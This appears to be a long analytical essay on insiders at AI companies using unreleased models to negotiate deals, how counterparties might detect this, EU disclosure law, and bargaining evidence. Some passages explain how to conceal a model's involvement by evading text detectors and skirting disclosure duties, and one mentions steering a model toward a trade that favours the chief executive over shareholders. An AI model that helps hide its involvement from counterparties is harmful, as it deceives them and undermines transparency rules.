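AI companies are still working out what an agent owes the client it negotiates for. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) cites an October 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had consulted law firms about how an agent can press its client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome. One idea was a signed document setting out the agent's task and rules, like a power of attorney. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its client and how suspicious it should be of other agents. The company declined to comment.

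An agent that negotiates fairly may do nearly as well for its client as a ruthless one. Colliander reports that in Anthropic's book-trading experiment, agents told to be ruthless scored only 0.02 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents told to help everyone get a book they liked. Running on Opus instead of Haiku raised agents' scores six times as much.

### The role that suits an insider

For a large deal, an insider would do best to have a person speak and sign, and to use the private model to coach that person, analyze drafts, and give advice during breaks. This keeps the model away from the counterparty's questions and planted instructions, and avoids any disclosure rules for AI that talks directly to people. Letting the model negotiate directly makes more sense for large numbers of small contracts, where one bad deal does little harm.

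It is uncertain how much of the delegate's measured advantage would remain if the model only advised a person. The adviser's 7 percent gain in the chip game has a margin of error wide enough to include the delegate's whole gain, and Rana's coached negotiators did about as well as GPT-5 did alone. An insider might reasonably plan on keeping half of the advantage. If a private delegate would take 55 percent of the surplus, a person advised by the same model would then take 52 or 53 percent. The two or three points above an even split are worth about $1m in the founder's sale.

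The loss is likely to be largest in haggling over price, where GPT-5 was strongest and where a person who has to say a high opening number aloud may soften it. Writing down the opening offer and planned concessions before the meeting would help the person stick to them. Once the model has pointed out a hidden cost in clause 14, however, the person has little reason to ignore it.

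## Whether the other side can tell

If an executive does the talking and the private model only advises, an investor across the table might still notice that an AI is involved, that it is stronger than any AI the investor can buy, or that the terms are worse than they should be. Each of these takes different evidence. An investor can assume that an AI company uses AI without knowing which model it uses or how much that model has worsened the investor's terms.

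### Recognising an AI in conversation

Most of the evidence comes from Turing tests, in which people exchange messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat with both at once for five minutes. When the models were instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, people picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 percent of the time. They picked GPT-4o, which had no persona, only 21 percent of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

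*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused 557 pairs of conversations from that line of work to compare human judges with software. The people had been right 54.6 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. Their accuracy was 68.5 percent when the AI had no persona and 39.9 percent when a paragraph of instructions gave it one.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar result from a Finnish experiment. The paper predicted that people would beat chance, because a model should find it harder to imitate a Finn in Finnish. In 36 games, the judges gave 17 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and were undecided in 3. With so few games, the true success rate among judges who decided could be anywhere from about 34 to 69 percent.

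People may be better at spotting a machine when they have more time. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) set no time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. A large deal takes weeks, so in this respect it is closer to their test than to a five-minute chat. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the participants' only task was to look for the machine. An investor is busy with the price, and people who aren't looking for a machine can miss one for a long time, as Cicero's opponents did.

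A delegate that speaks aloud is easier to detect. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified 72.8 percent of spoken dialogues correctly, while nine AI judges averaged 45.3 percent. The people recognised 84 percent of the conversations with a machine, but they also mistook 30 percent of the purely human ones for conversations with a machine. If 200 of every 1,000 callers were machines, a listener with these error rates would flag 167 of the machines and 238 of the 800 people, so a flagged caller would probably be human.

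Software does better with text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, picked out the human conversation in 89.4 percent of Hager and colleagues' pairs. But an investor has only one conversation to examine, and GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77.4 percent when it judged conversations singly. Giving the AI a persona made little difference to GPTZero's accuracy, but general-purpose models were more easily misled. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 95.8 percent of pairs when the AI had no persona and 59.0 percent when it had one.

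GPTZero may be less accurate at detecting a private model's text. It was trained on the output of popular language models, and an outside detector can't have been trained on a model that only the company can use. GPTZero's accuracy fell to 59.0 percent on ELIZA, which Opus 4.6 recognised every time. The private model probably writes much more like its predecessors than ELIZA does, so the drop in accuracy should be smaller, but how large it would be is unknown.

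All of these rates come from conversation, most of it casual chat, so the 77.4 percent figure may not apply to a term sheet. A contract draft gives a detector more text, but lawyers copy standard clauses from each other, which could make human drafting look machine-written.

### Advice that a person passes on

Detectors such as GPTZero estimate how likely a language model would be to produce each word after the words before it, and they treat a text full of likely words as evidence that a machine wrote it. When an executive reads the model's advice and then speaks in their own words, most of that evidence disappears.

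Hager and colleagues also trained two simple classifiers on their conversations. The one that only counted how often each word appeared scored 47 percent, no better than chance, while the one that used context and word order scored 78 percent. This suggests that the clues lay largely in how the words were put together, which a person replaces when rephrasing the advice.

Only the substance remains, such as an offer of $124m or a pointed question about clause 14, and a good banker could have suggested either. This is an inference from how detection works, because the AI itself talked to the people in all of these experiments. No comparable test has measured whether judges can tell executives with an AI adviser from executives without one.

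The executive can still reveal the model's use through carelessness. Text pasted from the model into an email keeps its wording, which the other side may recognize. Long pauses before simple answers look odd, and so does being vague in the room but brilliant in writing an hour later. Consulting the model during breaks avoids most of these problems, since negotiators often step out to talk to their lawyers.

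### Signs of an unusually strong model

A counterparty that detects an AI still doesn't know how well it negotiates. GPTZero labels a text as human, AI or mixed, but doesn't measure bargaining ability. Other clues might indicate that ability, but each has a more ordinary explanation.

Speed is a weak clue that the other side has a private model. A company that returns detailed comments on a 300-page contract within an hour has almost certainly used AI, but it could have used a public model. A company with a private model can also hide its speed by holding the comments until the next morning. Thorough preparation is also a weak clue, because a negotiator who knows the problems in a supplier's other contracts may have a remarkable model or may have hired someone who used to work for the supplier.

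Zhu and colleagues found that in negotiations with several terms, GPT-4.1 correctly calculated the value of its own deal 5.4 percent of the time, compared with 99.6 percent for GPT-5. A company with early access to GPT-5 in 2025 would therefore have been much better at valuing complicated packages than one relying on GPT-4.1 alone. The other side could not have told from this accuracy that the company had a better model, because someone using a spreadsheet could have been just as accurate.

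The two Claude 4.5 models often added explanations to a final answer that should have contained only the agreed terms, and about a third of their final answers broke the required format. Someone who knew a family of models well might recognize it by such a habit, but the habit would not show that the model was a strong negotiator. The other side would not see the habit if a person did the talking.

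Consistency is a more distinctive sign of an AI negotiator. A human team would struggle to negotiate with forty suppliers at once without ever forgetting a concession or offering one supplier something that undermines the company's position with another. But each supplier sees only its own talks, so suppliers could notice the pattern only if several of them compared notes, and even then a strict procurement department could also explain it.

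A leak is probably the most likely way for the secret to come out, and one remark from an employee could reveal more than months of studying emails. The people who run the model know about it, and the company's deal team, bankers and outside lawyers may too. If the deal ends up in court, the other side may also obtain the records.

Secrecy is also harder in fundraising, because an AI company wants investors to know about the unreleased models that help justify its share price. An investor who has just watched a demonstration knows the model exists and can guess that it helped prepare the pitch, so the insider can hope to conceal only how they used it.

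### How many deals would reveal a loss

A counterparty could try to detect the AI from the results of its negotiations alone, but this works poorly because outcomes vary so much. Anthropic measured a stronger agent's effect on prices by comparing 161 items that had each sold at least twice in its parallel markets, but the participants did not notice the effect.

The spread of results in *PieArena* allows an estimate of how many deals a counterparty would need. In the 68 property deals, the 95 percent interval for the students' average share was 35.5 to 44.2 percent. Half the width of that interval, 4.35 points, is 1.96 standard errors, so one standard error is 2.2 points. Multiplying that by the square root of 68 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points for a single deal.

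Suppose a counterparty knows that it should get 50 percent on average. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real loss, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of comparable deals it needs is:

deals needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / average loss)²

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Halving the loss quadruples the number of deals needed to detect it. Results in the job offer were more scattered, with a standard deviation of about 30 points by the same steps, so detection takes even longer.

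| Average loss per deal | Deals needed, price only | Deals needed, several terms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points of the surplus | 26 | 69 |
| 5 points | 105 | 277 |
| 2.5 points | 421 | 1,107 |

The students lost about 10 points when they haggled with GPT-5. A well-equipped counterparty might lose up to 5 points to a private model one release ahead if the model negotiated as a delegate, and 2 or 3 points if it only advised a person. The rows with the largest numbers are therefore the most realistic for an insider's deals.

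With a single deal, the test is nearly useless. It would flag a 10-point loss about 8 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when there was no loss. A company that raises money once a year from a changing group of investors gives none of them enough deals to learn anything.

Even these figures probably overstate how well the counterparty can tell, because they are based on the assumption that it can calculate its share of the surplus, which requires knowing the other side's reservation value. Suppose the buyer in the founder's sale would have paid up to $140m and settles at $124m, for a gain of $16m. The buyer got 40 percent of a $40m surplus if the founder's floor was $100m, or half of a $32m surplus if it was $108m, but it sees the same price in both cases.

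Having to guess the seller's floor makes the buyer's estimate of its own share noisier. Around a price of $120m, each $1m of error in the guess moves the estimated share by about 1.25 points. If the guesses are typically wrong by $10m in either direction, the standard deviation of the estimated share rises from 18 to about 22 points, and the buyer needs 39 deals instead of 26 to detect a 10-point loss.

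A consistent error is worse because studying more deals doesn't correct it. A buyer that always puts the seller's floor $8m too high would mistake a 40 percent share for an even split. A skilled seller has good reason to encourage that mistake, since leading the buyer to overestimate the floor is an old way to get a better price, and it can also keep the buyer from noticing the loss.

A counterparty that often deals with the company can compare the terms it got before and after some date without knowing anyone's floor, as long as the floors haven't changed. This takes more data, because both averages are uncertain. For price-only deals, detecting a 10-point drop takes about 53 deals on each side of the date, and detecting a 5-point drop takes about 210. The counterparty would also have to rule out other causes, such as a change in the market or a new rival.

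Collecting 105 comparable deals would also take the counterparty more than ten months at ten deals a month, while the leading companies were releasing models every four or five months in 2025. By the time the pattern was clear, the counterparty could probably buy a model as good as the one that had caused it. A group of small suppliers could avoid this delay by pooling their records. Forty suppliers with three deals each would have 120, enough to detect a 5-point loss on price if their deals are similar and they can estimate the company's limits.

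### What an insider has to disclose

The law can help a counterparty find out that an AI is involved, but mainly when the AI communicates with them directly. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, published in July 2026.

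The guidelines list negotiating and concluding contracts among the AI agent tasks that the disclosure duty covers. An agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for, even when the person it is talking to represents a company. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough. The duty doesn't apply when it is obvious that the agent is an AI, but the European Commission limits this exception to cases with almost no doubt. The duty also doesn't cover exchanges purely between machines if no person is meant to see the output.

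A company cannot avoid these rules by keeping its model unreleased. If it builds a chatbot and puts it into service in the EU for its own use, it counts as a provider. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, but not tests in real-world conditions, so an insider could hardly claim that using the model in a live financing was research.

The European Commission says that Article 50(1) does not cover AI that interacts with the other party only indirectly, such as when customer service staff use it to help them communicate. The guidelines also exempt AI-written replies that have been "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors". Under Article 50(1), an executive can therefore stay silent about using a model if they read, correct and send its drafts themselves, but not if the model answers investors and they merely could have stepped in.

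Written drafts may fall under another duty. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text to mark it in a machine-readable form and to give people who receive it a way to check the mark. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator, confirms that the delay did not apply to the duty on systems that talk directly to people. Both duties are therefore in force in December 2026. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 February 2027 as the deadline for a remaining part of the marking rules, which requires different companies' watermark detection to work together.

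A term sheet that the model wrote could therefore carry a mark that an investor's software can find. The exemption for business applications is unlikely to help, because it covers only strictly technical output that stays inside the company. The duty to mark text applies when the model rewrites a passage so that its style and meaning change, but not when it corrects grammar. A bare number needs no mark, so the model can suggest a price without leaving one. The mark is also lost when the executive says the same thing aloud. If the investor does find a mark, it proves that an AI produced the text, which the investor probably assumed already.

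American state laws are narrower. California's bot-disclosure law, in force since 2019, prohibits passing off a bot as human online to deceive someone into a sale or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an account whose actions are all or nearly all automated, so it doesn't cover an executive with an AI adviser. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires businesses to disclose generative AI in consumer transactions when a customer clearly asks, so it has little bearing on a financing between companies. States revise these laws often, so a company planning to use an AI delegate should check the current text where its counterparty is based.

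## What the other side does once it knows or suspects

An investor who learns that a model is writing the other side's messages may offer less and trust the messages less. The discount is the amount by which a counterparty lowers its offers or its trust because of an AI. Researchers can isolate part of it by telling people that they face an AI when they actually face a person.

### What an AI label costs

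Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, analysed how 2,234 people in the United States bargained online in groups of three. In each round, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and steadily lost value as the round went on. The players could not talk, and made offers by clicking on a grid of possible divisions. Each group stayed together for ten rounds, and one round chosen at random set each player's bonus.

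In one experiment, every player was a person, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Players couldn't see their own label, so they couldn't change how they played to match it. In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18 percent less than the £0.879 earned by those labelled "Human". The gap barely changed over the ten rounds.

Worse terms accounted for 71 percent of the gap. The rest arose because players labeled AI joined 83.5 percent of final deals, compared with 88.2 percent for players labeled human. Players labeled AI were offered less from the start. When players labeled human faced one opponent with each label, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the one labeled human and 2.4 to the one labeled AI. Players who unknowingly carried the AI label themselves made similar offers, 3.2 points and 2.6.

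A player labelled as an AI did worst when the other two players were labelled as human. The gap was £0.223 in those groups, compared with £0.117 in groups where two of the three players had the AI label. An AI delegate that joined a group of human investors would be in the first, less favourable position.

The 18 percent is measured against opponents who gained at the player's expense. In groups with only human labels, players averaged £0.805, so the AI label cost a player about 10 percent compared with that average. The mixed groups earned about as much in total as the all-human ones, which suggests that the label mostly moved money between players.

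If two parties split a surplus in the ratio of 0.725 to 0.879, the one with the AI label gets 45 percent. In the founder's sale, this would cost her $1.9m, nearly all of the $2m she might gain from a private delegate one release ahead. The conversion is rough because two parties can't turn to a third player. The discount may not disappear when people know that the AI represents a company. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players acted on behalf of people, and the gap was still £0.148, compared with £0.160 when the AI seemed to act for itself.

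It would be wrong to subtract this discount from every estimate of a model's skill. The students who gave up 60.3 percent of the surplus to GPT-5 knew it was an AI, so that share already includes any discount they applied. An insider would face the same discount with a public AI delegate as with a private one, so it matters mainly when the insider chooses between an AI delegate and a person.

### Offering less and accepting more

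In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, 78 participants at the University of Osaka divided 100 points in at most three stages. Player 1 made the first offer, player 2 could refuse it and make a second, and player 1 could refuse that and make the last. With each new stage, player 1's points kept 60 percent of their value and player 2's kept 40 percent. A selfish player 1 could demand all 100 points in the last stage, so player 2 would have to offer 60 in the second. That would leave player 2 with 40 points, worth 16 at the start. A player 1 who expected everyone to be selfish would therefore open by offering 16.

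Almost nobody did. People opened with much more, and how much depended on whom they faced.

| | Facing a person | Facing GPT-5.4 | Facing GPT-5.4, whose points could pay a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

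People gave the AI 3.5 points less, which would be $1.4m of the surplus in the founder's sale. They were no more likely to refuse an unfair offer from it than from a person. When its points could earn someone money, they accepted almost everything, although GPT-5.4 nearly always offered the same 40 points. A company's delegate always bargains for people who profit, so this condition is the closest to an insider's situation. The difference in acceptance is less certain than it looks, because each condition had only 26 participants, who each answered several offers. They also had to infer that someone might benefit, because they were told only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings.

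In a much larger experiment, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*) also found lower offers. They had 2,905 people play five standard games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for a participant, who kept the earnings. When people divided money with a partner who could refuse, they offered 6 percent less if ChatGPT would decide for the partner. In a game where trusting the partner could benefit both players, 62 percent trusted ChatGPT, compared with 74 percent who trusted a person. People also demanded very slightly more when ChatGPT made the offer than when a person did, the opposite of the Osaka result.

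Other evidence favours the AI's owner. In *Bargaining with algorithms*, which covers five studies of bargaining with businesses and private sellers, Shen and Jin (2024) found that people adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm had made the offer, because they thought the algorithm was precise and knew the market. In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) found that consumers resisted unfavourable treatment less when it came from an AI, but also gave an AI less credit for favourable treatment.

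The results conflict partly because people make and accept offers for different reasons. Someone who offers more than necessary may want to be fair or avoid offence, and a machine gives them less reason to do either. Someone who receives a poor offer from a machine may accept it because a machine seems less likely to mean an insult and its number may look well researched. But a recipient who thinks the owner is using the machine to take advantage of them may refuse. People did so in a repeated game that Fu and colleagues review, rejecting unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person.

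If generosity explains most of the discount, professional negotiators should apply less of it, because they are less generous to begin with. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) pooled 146 studies that compared how people responded to machines and to humans who behaved the same way. People were less helpful and generous toward machines by 0.65 standard deviations. In economic games that called for strategy, the difference was only 0.09 standard deviations and could easily be chance. People were also about as willing to take the risk of relying on a machine as on a person. The review's search ended in February 2024, so it covers few conversations with modern language models.

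The model's conduct also affects the discount. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested selfish, cooperative and fair AI agents on 1,152 people in games where players could talk before choosing whether to cooperate. Only the fair agents won as much cooperation as people did. An insider who tells a delegate to press for every dollar may therefore increase the discount, at least where the deal depends on goodwill.

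### When the AI only advises, or may not be there

Most of these experiments are weak evidence about an executive who only takes a model's advice. The nearest evidence is Bahmani's (2026) York University dissertation, *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation*, in which business students negotiated three terms of a technology deal over Zoom. Some of the 115 students in the analysis were falsely told beforehand that their counterpart had trained with AI bots and might have an AI coach.

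The news made no significant difference on average. Women scored 94 out of a possible 160 points with the news and 112 without it, while men scored 109 and 105. The standard errors imply only 16 women in each condition, so a few bad negotiations could have produced much of the women's drop. A second experiment, with 290 adults who negotiated against a chatbot posing as a person, showed the same pattern more weakly. Women scored 84 with the news and 91 without it, and men scored 93 and 87. Neither change was significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Bahmani tested whether feeling threatened explained the pattern and found no evidence that it did.

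These scores measure only how the people who heard the news did. In a deal with room for trades, a lower score for one side doesn't prove the other side did better. An insider can't count on an adviser's reputation to intimidate the counterparty, but the experiments also give little reason to expect that the counterparty's knowing about the adviser will consistently hurt the insider.

Suspicion alone may matter even less. Dvorak and colleagues told some players that their partner could hand the decision to ChatGPT, but not whether the partner had done so. These players behaved about the same as they did toward people, even though they expected others to delegate. Secrecy raised delegation slightly, from 38 to 41 percent of decisions. An investor who assumes that an executive has consulted a model is in a similar position, but with much more money at stake and weeks to think.

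### How much a rational listener believes

With that much time and money, an investor might ask why they should believe anything the company says in its own interest. The answer doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the claim.

Suppose that only the founder knows what her software is worth to the buyer. The buyer considers all values from $100m to $140m equally likely and can't check what she says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such talk can convey, and *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a lecture for MIT students, sets out the standard example. On a scale where $100m is 0 and $140m is 1, the buyer wants its estimate to match the true value. The founder wants the estimate to be too high by b, her bias, and no higher, perhaps because she will work for the buyer afterwards and have to meet its expectations. Each side's loss is the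 square of the distance between the buyer's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

She can't credibly state the exact value, because a buyer who believed her would give her a reason to add a little. She can only say which of several intervals contains it. The buyer then takes the midpoint of that interval as its estimate. At the boundary between two intervals, the founder must be indifferent between the two messages, so the estimate she wants there, which is the boundary plus b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Working this through gives:

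length of the next interval = length of this interval + 4b

If the first of N intervals has length L, together they cover N × L + 2b × N(N − 1), and this total must equal 1. Since L has to be positive:

N(N − 1) < 1 / (2b)

| Bias b | The same bias in the founder's sale | Most messages possible | What she can credibly say about the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $2m | 3 | Below $105.3m, from there to $118.7m, or above that |
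| 0.2 | $8m | 2 | Below $104m, or above it |
| 0.25 or more | $10m or more | 1 | Nothing |

A negotiator's claims are vaguest when the news is good, because that is when she has the most reason to exaggerate. If she wants the other side's estimate to be as high as possible whatever the truth, she can convey nothing about the value.

This formula has no term for eloquence. With a bias of 0.05, the buyer's estimate is $102.7m, $112m or $129.3m, depending on the message. Weighted by how often the buyer would hear each message, these estimates average $120m, the same as the buyer's estimate before the seller spoke. However persuasive an AI model is, it can raise the average estimate of a buyer who understands the seller's motives only if the buyer makes a mistake.

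A rational buyer also has no reason to distrust the founder's claims more because a model wrote them, since the buyer already allows for her self-interest. Contract terms are different, because a stronger model might be better at hiding a cost in them. If the buyer sees a 20 percent chance of a hidden $10m cost, the deal is worth $2m less to the buyer, and the founder may have to accept a lower price even if she never meant to hide anything.

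### What the rational argument leaves out

Real listeners make mistakes. Shen and Jin's participants gave weight to an algorithm's offer because of who seemed to have calculated it. Buyers may also fail to ask why they are hearing one fact and not another. If a well-written pitch leads the buyer to overvalue the company by $3m, and the sides split the surplus evenly, the founder gets $1.5m more. A bank with its own analysts should be harder to mislead than a consumer, so an experiment with consumers probably overstates what eloquence could earn in a large deal.

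A better model can also find true facts that help its owner. It might read ten years of a buyer's filings and show that the buyer's plan for a rival product leaves out the cost of moving customers. The buyer can check this, so it doesn't have to trust the founder. If she can prove her company's value, staying silent can hurt her, because a careful buyer will assume that a seller with good evidence would have shown it.

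The buyer can also judge a trade that affects its own costs, such as the early closing date, without trusting the seller. The seller doesn't need to be persuasive to offer such a trade, but does need to think of it.

Even claims that can't be verified can help when they compare options. Wolitzky gives an example in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so it can credibly say which suits the buyer better. This raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and both sides gain. Wolitzky warns that such results may be fragile, because a seller may slightly prefer to sell one of the goods. If one has a higher margin, for instance, the buyer has reason to doubt the recommendation.

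Careful listening therefore removes most of what a model gains by changing the counterparty's beliefs, but the counterparty needs other precautions against a model that prepares better or spots more trades.

### Using a model or an adviser of its own

The counterparty's most direct precaution is to use a good public model itself. If the founder had a private delegate slightly better than GPT-5, a buyer who used GPT-5 would cut the founder's expected share from about 65 percent to 55 and recover $4m of a $6m disadvantage. The remaining $2m would come from the private delegate's lead over GPT-5. The main drawbacks for the buyer are the time it takes to brief the model and the risk of giving it confidential information.

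The saving will be smaller if people ignore the model's advice, and the advice may also lead them to reject more offers. In the chip-trading game run by Zhu, Thain and colleagues, players who consulted an AI adviser accepted 40.3 percent of the offers they received, compared with 49.8 percent for those who chose not to. The advice may have helped players spot bad offers, or people may have asked for help when an offer already looked doubtful. Rejecting more offers helps the buyer only if it later gets something better than what it rejected.

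A human adviser can supply what a model lacks, such as knowledge of recent deals that never became public. An adviser who charges 1 percent of a $120m price costs $1.2m, and must recover at least 3 percent of the $40m surplus to be worth the fee. The adviser's own interests can also bias the advice, since a banker who gets paid only if the deal closes will tend to recommend closing it. Lu (2017) studied a decision-maker who hears from several biased experts, and found that it helps if their biases are small and opposite. In the founder's sale, the buyer could ask both the banker and an adviser on a fixed fee who would rather the buyer waited. Even then, Lu found, the decision-maker can't expect to learn the whole truth.

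### Shrinking what skill can affect

Another bidder or supplier limits what a skilled opponent can win. If the buyer finds a comparable product at a total cost of $125m, its reservation value falls from $140m to $125m. If the new alternative becomes the starting point for the split, a founder with a 55 percent share would get $113.8m instead of $122m, and the 5 percentage points that her private model wins would be worth $1.25m instead of $2m. Searching takes time and reveals the buyer's plans to more people. If only a few companies can supply what the buyer needs, it may not find a useful alternative.

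Standard terms remove clauses from the negotiation. An investor can insist on the same contract as every other investor in the round, which protects it from an ingenious clause and from having to read as fast as the model. But standard terms also block useful trades. If they rule out the early closing date in the founder's sale, the surplus falls by $4m and each side loses $2m. For the buyer, that is as much as it saves by keeping a private model from taking an extra 5 percent of the surplus. Standard terms therefore make most sense for clauses where neither side would gain much from an exception. They offer no protection on price if the parties still haggle over it.

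### Making claims expensive to fake

The counterparty can also ask for proof, and for a warranty where proof is impossible. A warranty is a promise in the contract that a statement is true, with damages if it isn't. It deters a lie when:

chance of discovery × damages > gain from the lie

If a false claim about customers raises the founder's price by $5m, and the buyer would discover it half the time, the damages must exceed $10m to deter her. She must also be able to pay them. A third party can hold part of the price in escrow, though she will probably ask for a higher price in return.

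Proof and warranties remove most of the advantage of false or exaggerated claims. They don't reduce the advantage gained from true facts and good trades, which also benefit the counterparty. They don't protect against a one-sided clause that the contract states openly. They also require spending on lawyers and investigation, and some deals fail because an honest seller won't guarantee something uncertain.

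### Waiting

The other side can take away the AI's speed advantage by waiting. If a buyer expects to gain $18m from the deal and discounts future money at 15 percent a year, waiting three days costs it about $22,000. That is very little for a chance to check a claim or have someone else read the draft.

Waiting four months for a better public model costs the buyer $0.9m. If the new model removed a 5-point disadvantage, the buyer would recover $2m. But the company may have another private model by then, and a stronger private model may have finished its analysis before the delay began. A company with several interested investors can also set a deadline, so that a buyer who waits loses the deal.

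Delay can work better against an algorithm that learns from what buyers do. In *Bargaining with Algorithms* (Porat, 2024), consumers bought over several rounds while an algorithm set each person's price based on their earlier purchases. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, consumers held back early purchases to get lower prices later, and did so more when they knew how the algorithm worked. An investor who knows that a delegate treats fast replies as a sign of impatience could reply more slowly for the same reason.

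### Disclosure and equal access

Asking the company to disclose its use of AI takes the counterparty almost no effort and removes the advantage of surprise. The counterparty should also ask which model the company is using and whether outsiders can get it. Knowledge alone didn't raise the average score in Bahmani's experiments, so disclosure mainly helps a counterparty that acts on it, for example by hiring an adviser or demanding a warranty.

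Disclosing that it uses an AI may hurt the company. Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) let people choose whether to bargain with a person, a person with an AI aid, or an AI alone. According to Fu and colleagues' review, many preferred a human opponent even when that cost them money. When trust falls, as it did in Dvorak and colleagues' games, both sides can lose because they miss trades that require it. The companies with the most to lose from disclosure therefore have the most reason to stay silent, so a disclosure rule defeats its purpose unless the counterparty can verify the answer.

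Equal access goes further, because the company would let the counterparty use the same unreleased model throughout the talks. In the founder's sale, this could bring a 55 percent share back to 50 and return $2m to the buyer. It could also help both sides find trades. But the company would give up its advantage and take on a security risk, so it has little reason to agree unless the counterparty can insist.

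Access would also have to be equal in practice. The company's staff know the model's habits and may have better scaffolding or far more computing time. A third party could run separate copies for each side, keep each side's limits confidential and give both the same computing budget, at some cost to both.

The company could instead promise to use only released models in the talks. This would remove the same private lead without requiring it to hand over any secret software. The counterparty could hardly check the promise from the messages it receives, so it would need a warranty backed by access to the company's usage records. Even that would not undo analysis the unreleased model finished before the promise.

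## Working out the gain with investors and business partners

When an AI company raises money by selling new shares, the two sides usually negotiate mainly over its valuation, which is what they agree the company is worth before the new money arrives. Suppose a company wants to raise $30bn and would accept a valuation as low as $800bn, while the investor would go as high as $900bn. Valuations of this size are realistic, since Anthropic's latest was $965bn in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

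### From a share of the surplus to a stake

The investor's stake is the new money divided by what the company is worth once it has that money:

stake = $30bn / (valuation + $30bn)

If the two sides settle at the midpoint of the range, the valuation is $850bn and the investor gets 3.41 percent of the company. If the company does as well as GPT-5 did when it haggled over price with business students, it gets 60.3 percent of the range, which raises the valuation to $860.3bn and lowers the investor's stake to 3.37 percent.

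The valuation has risen by $10.3bn, but the existing shareholders are only about $0.35bn better off, the value to them of an extra 0.04 percent of the company. Each additional $1bn of valuation gains them about $34m, so the whole $100bn range between the two limits is a surplus of only about $3.4bn.

| Outcome | Valuation | Investor's stake | Gain for existing shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | $850bn | 3.41% | – |
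| Company gets 53 percent | $853bn | 3.40% | $0.10bn |
| Company gets 55 percent | $855bn | 3.39% | $0.17bn |
| Company gets 60.3 percent | $860.3bn | 3.37% | $0.35bn |
| Even split, with a rival investor at $880bn | $890bn | 3.26% | $1.36bn |

The students had no AI, so 60.3 percent is too high an estimate against an investor with a good public model. A hopeful estimate is 55 percent if a private model negotiates for the executive, and 53 percent if it only advises the executive. Most of the gain would go to other people. A chief executive who owned 2 percent of the company would make about $3.4m from the 55 percent share.

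A rival investor is worth much more than GPT-5's edge over students. If one offers $880bn and the company can treat that as its new floor, the even split moves to $890bn, and existing shareholders gain nearly four times as much. If the company can only use the offer as a threat to leave, the valuation should still rise to $880bn, a gain of about $1bn. The higher floor also leaves less to bargain over. With only $20bn between the two limits, raising the company's share from 50 to 60.3 percent earns $67m.

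### Votes, vetoes and exclusivity

An investor with 3.37 percent of the votes has practically the same power as one with 3.41 percent, but other terms in the contract can matter for years. For example, an investor that also sells computing may want to be the company's only supplier. If the lack of competition makes the company pay 2 percent more on $100bn of purchases, exclusivity costs it $2bn, nearly six times what it would gain from GPT-5's advantage in negotiating the price.

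A company can also divide voting power differently from money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, describes a company belonging to the founders that will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters and have no claim on profits. A separate trust generally elects most of the board. Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares.

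Control terms also create a conflict of interest for the insider. Giving up $10bn of valuation would cost the shareholders about $341m, but a chief executive with a 2 percent stake would lose only $6.8m of that. If the investor drops its demand for a board seat in return, the chief executive gets much of the benefit. An insider could instruct a private model to pursue that trade, and the other shareholders might see only a slightly disappointing valuation.

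Deals with many terms leave more room for skill because the two sides rarely value each term equally. Suppose the investor wants a veto over new classes of shares, which is worth $0.2bn to the investor but would cost the company $1bn in lost flexibility. The company can offer to lower the valuation by about $18bn, which is worth $0.6bn to the investor, in exchange for dropping the veto. Each side is then $0.4bn better off, although the lower valuation would make the company look in the headlines as if it had bargained badly.

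Finding such a trade is worth slightly more than GPT-5's entire advantage on price. But a good public model might have found it too, and GPT-5 had no clear advantage over the students when the deal had seven terms.

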